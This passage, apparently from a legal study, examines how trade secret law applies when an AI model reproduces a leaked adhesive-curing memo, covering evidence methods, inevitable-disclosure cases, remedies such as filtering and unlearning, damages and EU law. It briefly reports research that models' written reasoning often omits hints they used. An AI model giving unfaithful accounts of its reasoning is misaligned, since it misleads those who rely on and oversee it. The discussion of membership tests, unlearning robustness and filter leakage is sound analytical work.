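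The ruling has limits. The court was reviewing the refusal of a temporary injunction, and it also relied on problems with secrecy and the lack of irreparable harm. Some of the evidence that the technologies were incompatible came from the former chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the result. Still, a developer could make both arguments. If its model's output is only that the adhesive needs heat and an additive, it is as general as "red" and "green". Curing settings are also no use to a chatbot company, which would help the developer show that it didn't use the secret in training, but not that its model didn't disclose the secret to the engineer.

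### Searching the training data

The adhesive maker could search the training data for the memo if the developer had kept the data and a court ordered access. In *WeRide*, Judge Davila let each side examine the other's source code before trial. He entered default against the defendants in April 2020 after they corrupted source code and destroyed emails, according to Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020). A developer that deleted training files after receiving the adhesive maker's letter could face similar sanctions. Beck Reed Riden advise owners to demand, no later than when they sue, that the other side preserve its records.

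Finding the memo proves that the model was exposed to it, but not that it memorized it. Finding only the numbers is weaker evidence, since "184 °C" must appear in many unrelated documents.

Failing to find the memo doesn't prove derivation either. The search may have missed a scanned page, a translation or a version that gives the temperature as 363 °F. Exact matching often failed even for the famous books that Liu and colleagues studied. The settings might also have come from fine-tuning data, from a document the system retrieved while answering, or from another model through distillation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* notes, however, that nobody has formally analysed whether distillation passes memorized material between models. If a thorough search of every training stage found nothing, derivation would be more likely, but a failed keyword search of one web crawl would show very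 little.

### Membership tests and planted markers

Without access to the training data, the adhesive maker could try membership inference, which estimates whether a model trained on a particular text. Models usually assign higher probability to text they trained on, so the tester measures the probability the model gives to each token of the memo. This requires sending the memo to the model, and many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

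A memo full of stock phrases is also easy to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. Testers therefore compare the score with another model's, with scores for slightly reworded versions, or with how far software can compress the text. These corrections haven't made the tests reliable. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that the tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger test that involved training many comparison models. In practical settings, it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

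Courts need to know how often a test wrongly identifies a document as training data. This rate is unknown for membership inference, because measuring it would require an otherwise identical model trained without the document. Some apparently good results have had another explanation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes a test on patents that seemed to work well until Maini and Suri showed that the two groups of patents differed in ways other than whether they were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend membership inference for auditing privacy across a whole data set, but not as evidence about a single document.

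Some researchers prefer to use planted markers, called canaries. Suppose the adhesive maker had put a random nine-digit reference number in the memo and kept a list of 999 other random numbers that it never used. An expert gives the model the words before the reference number and measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 numbers. If the model had never seen the memo, the real number would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the test has a known rate of false alarms.

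It misses many real cases, though, because it works only if the model memorized the marker. Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They couldn't detect a sentence repeated 100 times, but they could detect longer sentences repeated 1,000 times, with a score of 0.75 on the scale that Hayes and colleagues used. Larger models memorize more, but a single memo on an obscure forum would still be hard to detect this way.

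An owner also has to plant the marker before the leak, and a leaker who retypes only the settings won't copy the marker. If each employee's copy has a different number, a successful test could also identify whose copy leaked, which would help to prove that someone broke a duty of secrecy.

### Tracing an answer and training a control model

Even if the memo was in the training data, the adhesive maker still has to show that the answer came from it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training data in seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. It works for the institute's own models because their training data is public. A match shows where the same words appear in that data, but not whether they caused the output.

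Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer. They rely on approximations because an exact calculation for a large model would take too much computing power. A document that influenced an answer also may not state the fact in question. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts through the training data of a model with 8 billion weights, an ordinary keyword search was better than their method at finding passages that stated the fact, but their method was better at finding passages that had influenced the model.

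Researchers can also test for memorization by removing some of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes an experiment in which removing fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons reduced its accuracy on memorized text by 60%. If removing a few neurons stopped the model from giving the settings but left the rest of its chemistry knowledge intact, this would suggest that it had memorized the settings. But the same neurons often help the model recall other memorized material, and three numbers are harder to isolate than a memorized passage.

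The best evidence would come from a control model trained in the same way but without the memo, but training one is usually too expensive for a large commercial model. Experts could instead use a version saved before the developer added the memo, though it might be worse at chemistry simply because it's older. They could also train a pair of smaller models, one with the memo and one without, but the developer's full-size model might be able to derive settings that a smaller one can't.

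The expert also needs many samples. If the control model gives the settings once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 10,000 could easily miss them, while a sample of 100,000 would include them about ten times, enough to estimate the rate roughly. Several control models are better than one, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

### The model's own explanation

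The engineer could ask the model how it got the settings, but its reply would be weak evidence. A model that has memorized 184 °C can also generate a calculation that ends at 184 °C. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Later models may be more reliable, but the developer would have to show this for the model in question.

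An answer without written reasoning doesn't prove memory either, since models tested by Treutlein and colleagues identified a hidden city without writing out any steps. The developer's engineers also can't simply explain how the model reached its answer. Beck Reed Riden quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in May 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability."

A more useful test is to change the problem and see whether the answer changes. An expert could give the model a fictional datasheet for an adhesive that reacts more slowly. A model that calculates should suggest more heat or more time, while one repeating the memo may still give 184 °C for 11 minutes. Researchers have similarly altered mathematics problems so that they still looked familiar but needed a different strategy, and models that had trained on the originals failed to solve the altered versions. A model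 that passes the datasheet test can derive such settings, but it might still have remembered the memo when the engineer asked.

### How much a matching answer proves

Suppose the developer's records don't show whether the memo was in its training data. An expert trains two copies of a similar model, one with the memo and one without it, and asks both how to cure the adhesive.

The possible settings are every whole degree from 130 to 200 °C, every whole minute from 1 to 26, and additive levels from 0.1% to 2.0% in steps of 0.1%. That makes 71 × 26 × 20 = 36,920 combinations. The model exposed to the memo gives the exact combination in 5% of its answers. The control model gives it in 0.01%, which is better than blind guessing because its training included some chemistry.

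The engineer's answer is therefore 5 / 0.01 = 500 times more likely if the developer's model trained on the memo than if it didn't. To use this likelihood ratio, a court also needs a starting estimate of the odds that the memo was in the training data, based on other evidence such as how long the memo was online and whether crawlers visited the site. If those odds were 1 to 10, they become 500 to 10, or 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. If they were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 2, or about 33%, and the adhesive maker still loses.

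This calculation assumes that the engineer asked once. Suppose the adhesive maker's lawyers asked 1,000 times and showed the court only the one answer that matched. The control model has about a 9.5% chance of giving the right combination at least once in 1,000 answers, and the exposed model is almost certain to do so. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 500 to about 10.5, and odds of 1 to 10 become roughly even. The full record would weaken the adhesive maker's case further. An exposed model should have given the settings about 50 times, so a single match would be strong evidence that the model had never seen the memo. A court should therefore ask for every prompt and every answer.

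Public clues also weaken the inference. The control model's rate of 1 in 10,000 is what it would get by choosing at random from 10,000 combinations, such as 50 temperatures, 20 times and 10 additive shares. Suppose an expired patent gives a curing temperature of 180 to 189 °C for adhesives of this type, a datasheet gives a time of 10 to 14 minutes, and a published paper recommends an additive share of 0.6% to 0.9%. The table shows how the comparison changes as the control model learns each fact, if the exposed model's rate stays at 5%.

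| What public sources narrow down | Combinations left | Control model's rate | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the memo was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only general chemistry | 10,000 | 0.01% | 500 | 50 to 1 |
| Temperature | 2,000 | 0.05% | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Temperature and time | 500 | 0.2% | 25 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Temperature, time and additive | 200 | 0.5% | 10 | 1 to 1 |

The odds are even with all three clues, so the adhesive maker loses because it has the burden of proof. If the control model were good enough to give the settings in 5% of its answers, the match would prove nothing.

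These are the odds that the memo was in the training data, which isn't quite the same as the odds that it produced the answer. If a search of the developer's files finds the memo, the only question left is whether it produced the answer. Even with all three clues, the exposed model gives the settings ten times as often as the control model, so the memo would account for (5 − 0.5) / 5, or 90%, of its correct answers. The adhesive maker could therefore lose with these test results alone but win if the memo were also found in the developer's training data.

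## Inevitable disclosure and court orders against a model

If the adhesive maker proves that the model's curing settings came from the leaked memo, the company will want a court to stop the model from disclosing them to anyone else. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for about two centuries, because employees who change jobs remember their old employers' secrets and a judge can't order them to forget.

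### Secrets in a person's memory

Some courts used to let former employees use whatever they could remember. A trial judge in Washington State did so after three salesmen left an insurance agency in 1993 and solicited its clients for a rival. One of them, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest clients so well that he didn't need a list, so the judge awarded nothing for those fifty. Rieck owed $5,969.50, while a colleague who had done much the same thing owed $73,306.

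The Supreme Court of Washington rejected the distinction between written and memorized information in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999). It held that a secret formula doesn't stop being a secret when an employee memorizes it. It also quoted a treatise that criticized the old rule for rewarding a good memory and punishing forgetfulness.

Robert Martin, a pension analyst in Ohio, took no documents when he left a firm with about 500 clients. Working from memory, he persuaded 15 of them to become his clients. The Ohio Supreme Court held in *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008) that he had still misappropriated the client list, and he owed the firm the $25,973 in fees it had lost. Most states now follow this rule, though Georgia protects customer lists only in tangible form.

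A developer therefore gains little by arguing that its model holds no file containing the memo. But a former employee may use the general skill and knowledge she gained in her old job, even against the employer that trained her, and this limit on the rule matters as much for models as for people.

According to FindLaw's *The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2016), courts separate the two by asking whether others in the industry know the information, whether manuals or courses teach it, and whether the employee had started to learn it before taking the job. They are also reluctant to protect information so bound up with an employee's experience that she couldn't get a comparable job without using it. A technician who leaves the adhesive maker can take her feel for how time trades off against temperature, but not the figures 184, 11 and 0.7.

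This distinction is usually easier to apply to a model, because it learned its general chemistry from thousands of published sources and not from the adhesive maker. The distinction becomes difficult to apply if a provider breaches its contract by training on a customer's confidential conversations. The model might then get better at adhesive chemistry in general without repeating a particular setting, and a court would have to decide whether the customer can claim that improvement. Under the rule for employees, the customer probably couldn't, although it could still sue for breach of contract.

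### Goodrich's space suits and PepsiCo's playbook

Martin had already used what he remembered. An employer that sues before any misuse has to show threatened misappropriation, which both the UTSA and the DTSA allow courts to prevent. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, explain that courts usually require words or conduct that point to imminent misuse. Knowing a secret and having a reason to use it isn't enough. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, some courts will act without such evidence if the new job would unavoidably lead the employee to rely on the secret, even in good faith.

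Donald Wohlgemuth managed the space suit department at B. F. Goodrich, which had made pressure suits since 1934. In 1962 International Latex, a newer competitor, won the subcontract for the Apollo moon suit and hired him. Time's *Business Ethics The Doctrine of Secrecy* reported that Latex had underbid Goodrich and Wohlgemuth had received 15 pay increases in six years. When a colleague raised the ethics of leaving with Goodrich's information, he replied that loyalty and ethics had their price and Latex was paying it. He also said he would expect to use everything he knew for Latex's benefit.

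In *B. F. Goodrich Co. v. Wohlgemuth* (1963), the trial judge refused to intervene, but the Ohio Court of Appeals ordered Wohlgemuth, a former Goodrich employee, to keep the company's secrets. The court found no evidence that he had revealed any yet, but his remarks and the circumstances of his hiring by a new employer convinced it that there was a substantial threat he would. Goodrich had asked the court to bar him from space suit work altogether. The court declined, saying he had every right to take the job and use his experience there.

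PepsiCo got a much stronger order in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a Seventh Circuit decision whose text WIPO publishes. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had annual revenues above $500 million. He knew its three-year strategic plan, its 1995 prices and its "attack plans", which set out where it would spend extra money against rival brands. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job with Quaker, which made the sports drink Gatorade, and then told his superiors at PepsiCo that he was still considering the offer.

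Redmond and Quaker argued that Redmond would be carrying out an existing plan to combine distribution of two Quaker brands, and that PepsiCo's plans were useless for this because PepsiCo distributed its drinks in a completely different way. Redmond had also promised Quaker in writing not to disclose anyone else's secrets. But the existing plan consisted of one distribution agreement and a two-page summary of terms, so Redmond would have had to make many of the decisions himself.

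The Seventh Circuit held that Redmond would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's secrets in his new job at Quaker unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". Quaker could benefit without copying anything, because it could anticipate PepsiCo's moves. The judges compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the other team with the playbook before a big game. They upheld an order that kept Redmond out of the job through May 1995 and permanently barred him from disclosing the secrets.

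The order against Redmond also rested on the trial judge's finding that he had lied and couldn't be trusted. This mattered because his word was the only practical check on whether he was using the secrets. The finding carried particular weight on appeal because the judge had copied most of the rest of his opinion from PepsiCo's submissions, including the typing errors. The Seventh Circuit also approved two earlier decisions that had refused relief to employers who showed only that a skilled employee had taken a similar job with a competitor.

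### Why states disagree

California's courts rejected the doctrine in a case they acknowledged was very similar to PepsiCo's. Douglas Whyte sold Schlage's locks to The Home Depot, which accounted for 38% of Schlage's sales. He accepted a similar job with Schlage's competitor Kwikset on 3 June 2000, attended confidential meetings with The Home Depot for Schlage on 5 June, and resigned on 14 June. When a judge later ordered him to return documents, he handed over a rubbish bag of shredded paper and 16 destroyed disks.

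In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), the California Court of Appeal had "serious concerns" about the evidence, but it had to resolve conflicting accounts in favour of the trial judge's decision to refuse an injunction. The court held that inevitable disclosure can't replace proof of actual or threatened misappropriation. Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not agreed not to compete. The doctrine would have added that promise later, without his consent and without Schlage paying for it, in a state that refuses to enforce most such promises.

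New York's courts also disfavor the inevitable disclosure doctrine. JD Supra's *Inevitable Disclosure of Trade Secrets Doctrine Still Disfavored In New York* gives the example of a furnishings company that sued a former employee who had created its system for managing customer accounts and then taken a very similar job with a competitor. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete.

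Under the DTSA, which Congress passed in 2016, a court order can't prevent a person from "entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions it places on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with state laws that protect people's freedom to practise their trade. Dogan and Slater think these limits plainly rule out an order like PepsiCo's under federal law, and a federal judge in Oregon has agreed. Some federal judges in Illinois have nevertheless applied the inevitable disclosure doctrine when considering state and federal claims together. An Illinois employer can still ask for such an order under the state's statute.

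Halligan (2026), in *The historical development of the inevitable disclosure doctrine*, defends the doctrine as the ordinary power of courts to prevent a wrong. He traces that power to English cases from 1820 onwards, counts at least 17 states that have adopted the doctrine, and says that appeal courts routinely overturn orders that go too far. Dogan and Slater count only a handful of states, since they include only those whose courts would keep someone out of a job because disclosure seems inevitable, without a non-compete agreement or earlier misconduct.

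Their definition is more useful because it separates an order to keep a secret from an order not to take a job. One of Halligan's two main examples is the Goodrich case, in which the court let Wohlgemuth start his new job. Halligan also expects the DTSA to lead more states to adopt inevitable disclosure, although the Act forbids orders that stop someone from taking a job, the kind that made PepsiCo's case famous.

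Dogan and Slater object mainly to the doctrine's effect on workers. They cite research showing that executives change jobs less in states that seem to have adopted it. An employer that wants to restrict someone's next job can usually ask for a non-compete agreement when it hires them, and if state law forbids such an agreement, a court shouldn't use the doctrine to impose the same restriction.

### Whether a model will inevitably disclose a secret

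No court appears to have applied inevitable disclosure to an AI model as of December 2026. The argument for applying it is that a model is less able to keep a secret than Redmond was. He could have tried to put PepsiCo's prices out of his mind or asked Quaker's lawyers before a difficult decision, as he had promised. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model has no duty of confidence to anyone and can't reliably identify three numbers from its training as somebody's secret.

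Experts can also measure how often the model gives the settings, so a court doesn't have to rely on anyone's word. Judges in employment cases have had to guess the probability of disclosure from job titles and personalities. Suppose the settings appear in 2% of answers about curing this type of adhesive, and users ask 300 such questions a month. The model will give the settings about six times a month, with a 99.8% chance of doing so at least once. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disclosure is only about 3% in a month and 30% in a year.

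However, the same measurement makes the doctrine largely unnecessary. As the earlier timeline showed, once a developer has received a detailed letter about the stolen memo, each further answer that gives the settings is probably misappropriation. A measured rate of 2% is then direct evidence that more misappropriation will follow, which is a threat in the ordinary sense. The owner needs inevitable disclosure only if it can prove that the memo was in the training data but has never got the model to produce the settings, and in that case disclosure looks least inevitable.

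There are good arguments against applying the doctrine even then. The limit in the DTSA protects people who take jobs, so a developer can't use it to defend a model, but it does show how closely the doctrine is tied to employment. There is also no sign that Congress or the states meant to create a special rule for software. In addition, a developer can filter a model's output, so the service may never disclose the settings the model has learned, whereas nobody could keep Redmond's memory from influencing his decisions. The filtering argument fails for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

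An order against a model could also affect far more people than PepsiCo's order, which kept one man out of one job for about five months. Shutting down a general-purpose model because of three curing settings would take it away from millions of people who use it for unrelated tasks, such as writing emails. The Seventh Circuit wrote that an injunction must not exceed the owner's protectable rights, and the adhesive maker has no right to stop those uses.

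On the other hand, the main objection to the doctrine, that it can keep people from earning a living, doesn't apply to an order that stops a model from answering questions about one adhesive. The remaining objections concern users and competition, and a court can meet most of them by making the order narrow.

The objection applies in full when the secret is in an engineer's head. If a researcher leaves one AI laboratory for another and remembers how the first one trains its models, the result is an ordinary employment dispute, even though both employers make AI. In California, the first laboratory would have to prove actual or threatened misappropriation, as Schlage had to. Keeping the researcher out of the job and removing a memo from the new employer's training data address different risks, so neither remedy can replace the other.

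### Blocking answers and cleaning the training data

A court could order the developer not to give out the three settings in answers about curing, which comes closest to the order Goodrich got. The developer could comply by filtering the model's output, but a filter that searches for "184 °C" will miss "457 kelvin", "just under 185" or an answer spread over several messages.

A very precise filter can also reveal the secret. If the service answers questions about curing at 183 °C and 185 °C but refuses at 184 °C, a patient user can work out the temperature from the refusals. The developer could avoid this by refusing to recommend exact settings for any adhesive of this type, but this would also block many lawful answers. Having the model give a general range would usually be a better compromise.

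Case C needs more care, because the model could also have derived the settings from public sources. An order that blocks the settings entirely would also stop lawful derivation, which the adhesive maker has no right to prevent. A temporary order could still be justified to remove the advantage that the memo gave, but a permanent order would be hard to defend. A court should not issue any order in case B.

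An injunction also binds only the parties and people who act together with them, so it wouldn't stop an unrelated company that had downloaded the weights a year earlier.

A court could also order the developer to remove the memo from its data before it trains another model. The DTSA lets a court require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret, and this removal takes little work if the developer can find every copy. Removing the memo doesn't change the current model, so the court would also need to order a filter or something stronger. The developer would also have to check any training text that the current model had written, since that text might repeat the settings.

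There is good evidence that removing data before training works. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so the adhesive maker would also need the developer to keep the memo out of any documents its service retrieves.

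### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove information from a trained model. The developer assembles examples of text to remove, such as the memo, and text to keep, such as ordinary chemistry papers. The simplest method reverses the usual training on the memo, adjusting the weights so that "184" becomes less likely after "cure at". It also trains the model normally on the chemistry papers, to limit the damage to everything else. Other methods train the model to give a substitute answer or disrupt its internal calculations when the subject comes up.

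Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested the effect of compressing unlearned models by storing each weight less precisely, which companies routinely do to save money. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

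Further training can also bring back the information, much as fine-tuning brought back memorized books. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other such facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining.

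*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes one stronger method, which trains a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that has gone through unlearning. The copy learns the unlearned model's behaviour but inherits less of the information still hidden in that model's weights. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, this was about as robust as retraining from scratch on clean data and took 60–80% of the computing power. For a large commercial model, that would still be very expensive if the aim were to remove only three numbers.

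These studies mostly tried to remove whole subjects or sets of facts, so they are only a rough guide to removing a single memo. They still suggest that a court shouldn't accept a few clean answers as proof of removal. If 3,000 independent answers contain no copy of the settings, an expert can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers. The expert should repeat the test on a compressed copy of the model and after some harmless fine-tuning, especially if customers can compress or fine-tune the model themselves.

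Unlearning should bring the rate at which a model gives the secret down to that of a model trained without it, not to zero. In the earlier example, the model exposed to the memo gave the settings in 5% of its answers and a model trained without it gave them in 0.01%, so successful unlearning would reduce the 5% to about 0.01%. A model that gave the settings even less often would have lost some of its general knowledge, and the gap in its answers might itself point to the secret.

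Unlearning makes the most sense when a filter isn't enough, such as when the developer is about to let customers fine-tune the model. For a service the developer runs itself, a filter and clean data for the next model would probably protect the adhesive maker just as well.

### Royalties and temporary bans

In exceptional circumstances, a court can let a defendant keep using a secret if the defendant pays a reasonable royalty. The DTSA allows this when an injunction would be unfair, for no longer than the court could have banned the use. One example of exceptional circumstances in the UTSA is the innocent change of position discussed earlier.

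A royalty suits a manufacturer that innocently rebuilt its production line around the settings. It suits an AI developer much less well, even one that has spent heavily on training. A manufacturer can use the settings privately, but a chatbot discloses them to strangers, and enough answers could end the secret altogether. Paying a royalty for each answer would in effect let the developer keep distributing the memo's contents for a small fee each time.

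A temporary ban suits many secrets because they lose their value over time. PepsiCo's plans were for 1995, so keeping Redmond away until the end of May covered the months when the plans would have been most useful. Schlage told the court that most of its secrets stayed useful for two years. The California Court of Appeal noted that an injunction against misappropriation should last only long enough to remove the commercial advantage.

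A ban on the model's outputs could last as long as a competitor would need to find the adhesive maker's settings honestly. The maker spent 14 months testing every plausible combination, but a competitor with a good model might narrow the list and finish in about three weeks. Using the first figure instead of the second would lengthen the ban by more than a year. Courts usually ask what competitors could really do, so these bans may get shorter as models improve.

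During that time, the court might stop the developer from answering questions about this type of adhesive, or from selling the model to adhesive manufacturers. Withdrawing the whole model would be justified only if narrower measures had failed.

### Deleting a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested personal data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts.

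Later settlements had similar terms. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and the models derived from them, and not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

These orders show that deleting a model is a practical remedy, and that a company that gives up tainted data may also have to give up what it made from that data. They are limited precedents for trade secret cases, though, because they enforced privacy and consumer protection law, and because no judge had to decide after a full argument whether deletion went too far. Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its case, and the other three companies settled.

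Everalbum's facial recognition models were also very different from a general-purpose chatbot because they depended heavily on users' photos. The chatbot would be worth just as much without the leaked memo, and deleting its model would destroy a great deal of lawful work to remove something that a filter could mostly contain.

A court could justify deletion much more easily if the company described earlier that builds a model for industrial chemists had knowingly trained it on thousands of a competitor's stolen process files. Much of the model's value would then come from the theft. The court could order the company to delete the model and any smaller models distilled from it, then let it start again with lawfully obtained data.

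### Measuring the damages

A court can award money whether or not it grants an injunction. In Ohio, for example, Martin had to pay his former employer even though the trial court refused one. Under the DTSA, the owner can recover its actual loss, plus any gain the defendant made that isn't already counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty for the unauthorised disclosure or use.

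The calculation can be simple, as in the Washington insurance case. The trial judge heard conflicting evidence on what the lost business was worth and valued it at half of the commissions. Rieck's clients outside his top fifty brought in $11,939, so he owed half of that. The Supreme Court of Washington then sent the case back for the judge to add damages for the fifty clients Rieck had remembered.

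The adhesive maker would have to estimate what it lost because a competitor learned the settings. Suppose the competitor gets them from the model, improves its product and takes customers who had brought the adhesive maker $25,000 in profit each month. The loss is $350,000 if the competitor would otherwise have needed 14 months to find the settings, but about $17,000 if it could have found them in three weeks with another model and some laboratory tests. Better AI could therefore reduce what owners recover, even when they can prove that someone took their secret.

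The date of the answer matters just as much, since the developer owes nothing for customers who left because of an answer it gave before the January letter. The adhesive maker would need the developer's logs or the competitor's records to show which answer caused the loss.

The developer usually gains very little. It earned perhaps a few cents from the engineer's question and would have sold the same subscription if the memo had never leaked. The competitor may have gained much more by avoiding months of research, but it is liable only if it had reason to know where the settings came from.

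Courts also disagree about whether to award those avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out an award of about $285 million for development costs Syntel had saved. The court reasoned that TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and that an injunction already stopped Syntel from using them. An owner whose secret had reached the whole industry through the model would have a better claim, because an injunction could no longer undo the loss.

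A royalty might then be the most realistic measure. Dogan and Slater note that states often allow one when actual damages are hard to prove. The court would estimate what the two sides would have agreed for a licence. An adhesive manufacturer might have paid a few per cent of its sales for the right to use the settings privately. No sensible owner would have sold a chatbot company the right to disclose them to everyone for that price, so a royalty for disclosure should be much closer to the full value of the secret.

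Under the DTSA, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice the damages and order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. Copying the memo by accident wouldn't qualify. A developer would be at much greater risk if it tried the prompts in the adhesive maker's letter, saw the three settings appear and left the model running unchanged.

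## How European, British and Chinese law answer the same questions

Engineers in Munich, London and Shanghai can get the adhesive settings from a public online model as easily as one in Ohio can. The law in all three places resembles American law in its basics. The differences are mostly about what a developer must have known, who has to prove it, and what happens to a company that got the secret innocently.

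### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) required member states to bring their laws into line by 9 June 2018. It sets a minimum, so a country may give trade secret owners stronger protection, but under Article 1 it must keep certain safeguards for everyone else, including the list of lawful acts in Article 3 and the limits on court orders in Article 13. Germany could therefore be stricter with developers than the Directive requires, but it couldn't outlaw independent discovery. Dubey (2026) argues that this flexibility, combined with different national procedures, leaves companies that trade across borders uncertain about the law.

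Case B has the same result as in the United States, because Article 3 lists independent discovery as a lawful way to acquire a secret. Reverse engineering is slightly more restricted than in the United States. Anyone may study or test a product that is available to the public. If the product isn't public, the person must possess it lawfully and have no valid duty not to extract the secret. A customer that received the adhesive maker's curing software under a contract forbidding reverse engineering would probably break trade secret law by extracting the settings. US law is unsettled on this point. The Directive's preamble would let contracts restrict the study of any lawfully acquired product, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 3.

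In case A, the adhesive maker would normally rely on Article 4(4). Under it, a developer acts unlawfully if, when it acquired, used or disclosed the settings, it knew or should have known that they came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing them unlawfully. The preamble mentions people who learn this from an owner's notice, so the January letter would have much the same effect as in the earlier timeline.

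The adhesive maker also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the developer knew. Article 4(2)(a) makes it unlawful to copy, without authorisation, files "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder" that contain the secret. If the crawl was unlawful, so is every later disclosure by the developer, including those made before the letter. Under the DTSA, by contrast, acquiring a secret is wrongful only if the person knew or had reason to know of improper means.

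The developer has a good reply in case A, since a copy that a technician posted on a forum was no longer under the adhesive maker's control. The reply is weaker if the crawler took the memo from a folder that the IT department had left open on the adhesive maker's own server. The developer would then have to argue that an open folder amounts to permission. Even if the developer lost, Article 14 requires damages only from infringers who knew or ought to have known that they were acting unlawfully, so the adhesive maker might get nothing more than an order to stop.

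Under Article 13(3), a company that was innocent when it used or disclosed the secret can ask to pay the owner instead of being stopped, if an order would cause the company disproportionate harm and payment seems reasonably satisfactory for the owner. The payment can't exceed what a licence would have cost for the period in which the court could have banned the use. If a licence would have cost €5,000 a month and the ban would have lasted 14 months, the limit is €70,000. If a competitor with a good model could have found the settings in three weeks, the limit might be only about €3,500.

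Like the American royalty, this arrangement suits a manufacturer much better than a chatbot. Similarly, while a case is pending, Article 10(2) lets a court allow a defendant who deposits money to go on using a secret, but not to go on disclosing it.

### Whether a model counts as infringing goods

In *Silvaco*, Intel escaped liability because running a program isn't using the trade secrets in its source code. European law is tougher on companies that sell products made with a stolen secret. Article 4(5) covers anyone who makes, offers, imports, exports or stores "infringing goods" and knew or ought to have known of the unlawful use behind them. Article 2(4) defines these as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. If a competitor knowingly uses stolen settings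 to cure its adhesive, the adhesive qualifies, and a wholesaler who has been told about the theft can be liable for selling it.

It is much less clear whether a model counts as "infringing goods". The adhesive maker would argue that developers distribute weights as files, that the definition covers a product's functioning, and that weights can spread across Europe faster than an adhesive can. Article 12 also lets a court deprive goods of their "infringing quality", which is roughly what unlearning tries to do to a model.

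The developer would answer that importing, exporting and storing apply to physical objects. The preamble also suggests giving withdrawn goods to charity. It mentions the use of secrets "for the provision of services" separately, so the drafters had services in mind and still left them out of the definition. The adhesive maker could say this shows the drafters wanted effective remedies against services too, but a court can provide those by prohibiting the disclosure, without classing the service as goods.

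The developer's argument seems right for a chatbot that customers use over the internet. Downloadable weights are more like an ordinary product, but the adhesive maker would still have to show a significant benefit. That would be much easier to show for the model built for industrial chemists than for a general-purpose one.

The wording of Article 4(5) is another obstacle because it requires an unlawful use "within the meaning of paragraph 3", which covers people who acquired the secret unlawfully or broke a duty. A developer that copied the memo innocently and became liable only after receiving a letter falls under paragraph 4 instead. Read literally, Article 4(5) then wouldn't apply to a deployer that sells access to the developer's model, although the deployer could still be liable under paragraph 4 for its own disclosures.

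Whether a model counts as "goods" may not matter much, because Article 12(1)(d) lets a court order the destruction of all or part of any "electronic file containing or embodying the trade secret". A court that followed the Munich judges in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, who found song lyrics fixed in a model's weights, could treat the weights as such a file. The copyright debate about what weights contain therefore has more bearing on trade secrets in Europe than in America. But Article 13 requires courts to consider third parties' interests, which weigh heavily against destroying a general-purpose model.

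### Britain

English judges developed their protection for secrets from the duty not to betray a confidence. Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, gave the standard account. Coco had designed a moped engine and spent three months discussing it with Clark, a company interested in making it, but the two never signed a contract. Clark broke off the talks, said it would use its own design, and was soon selling about 200 mopeds a week with a piston that Coco had designed.

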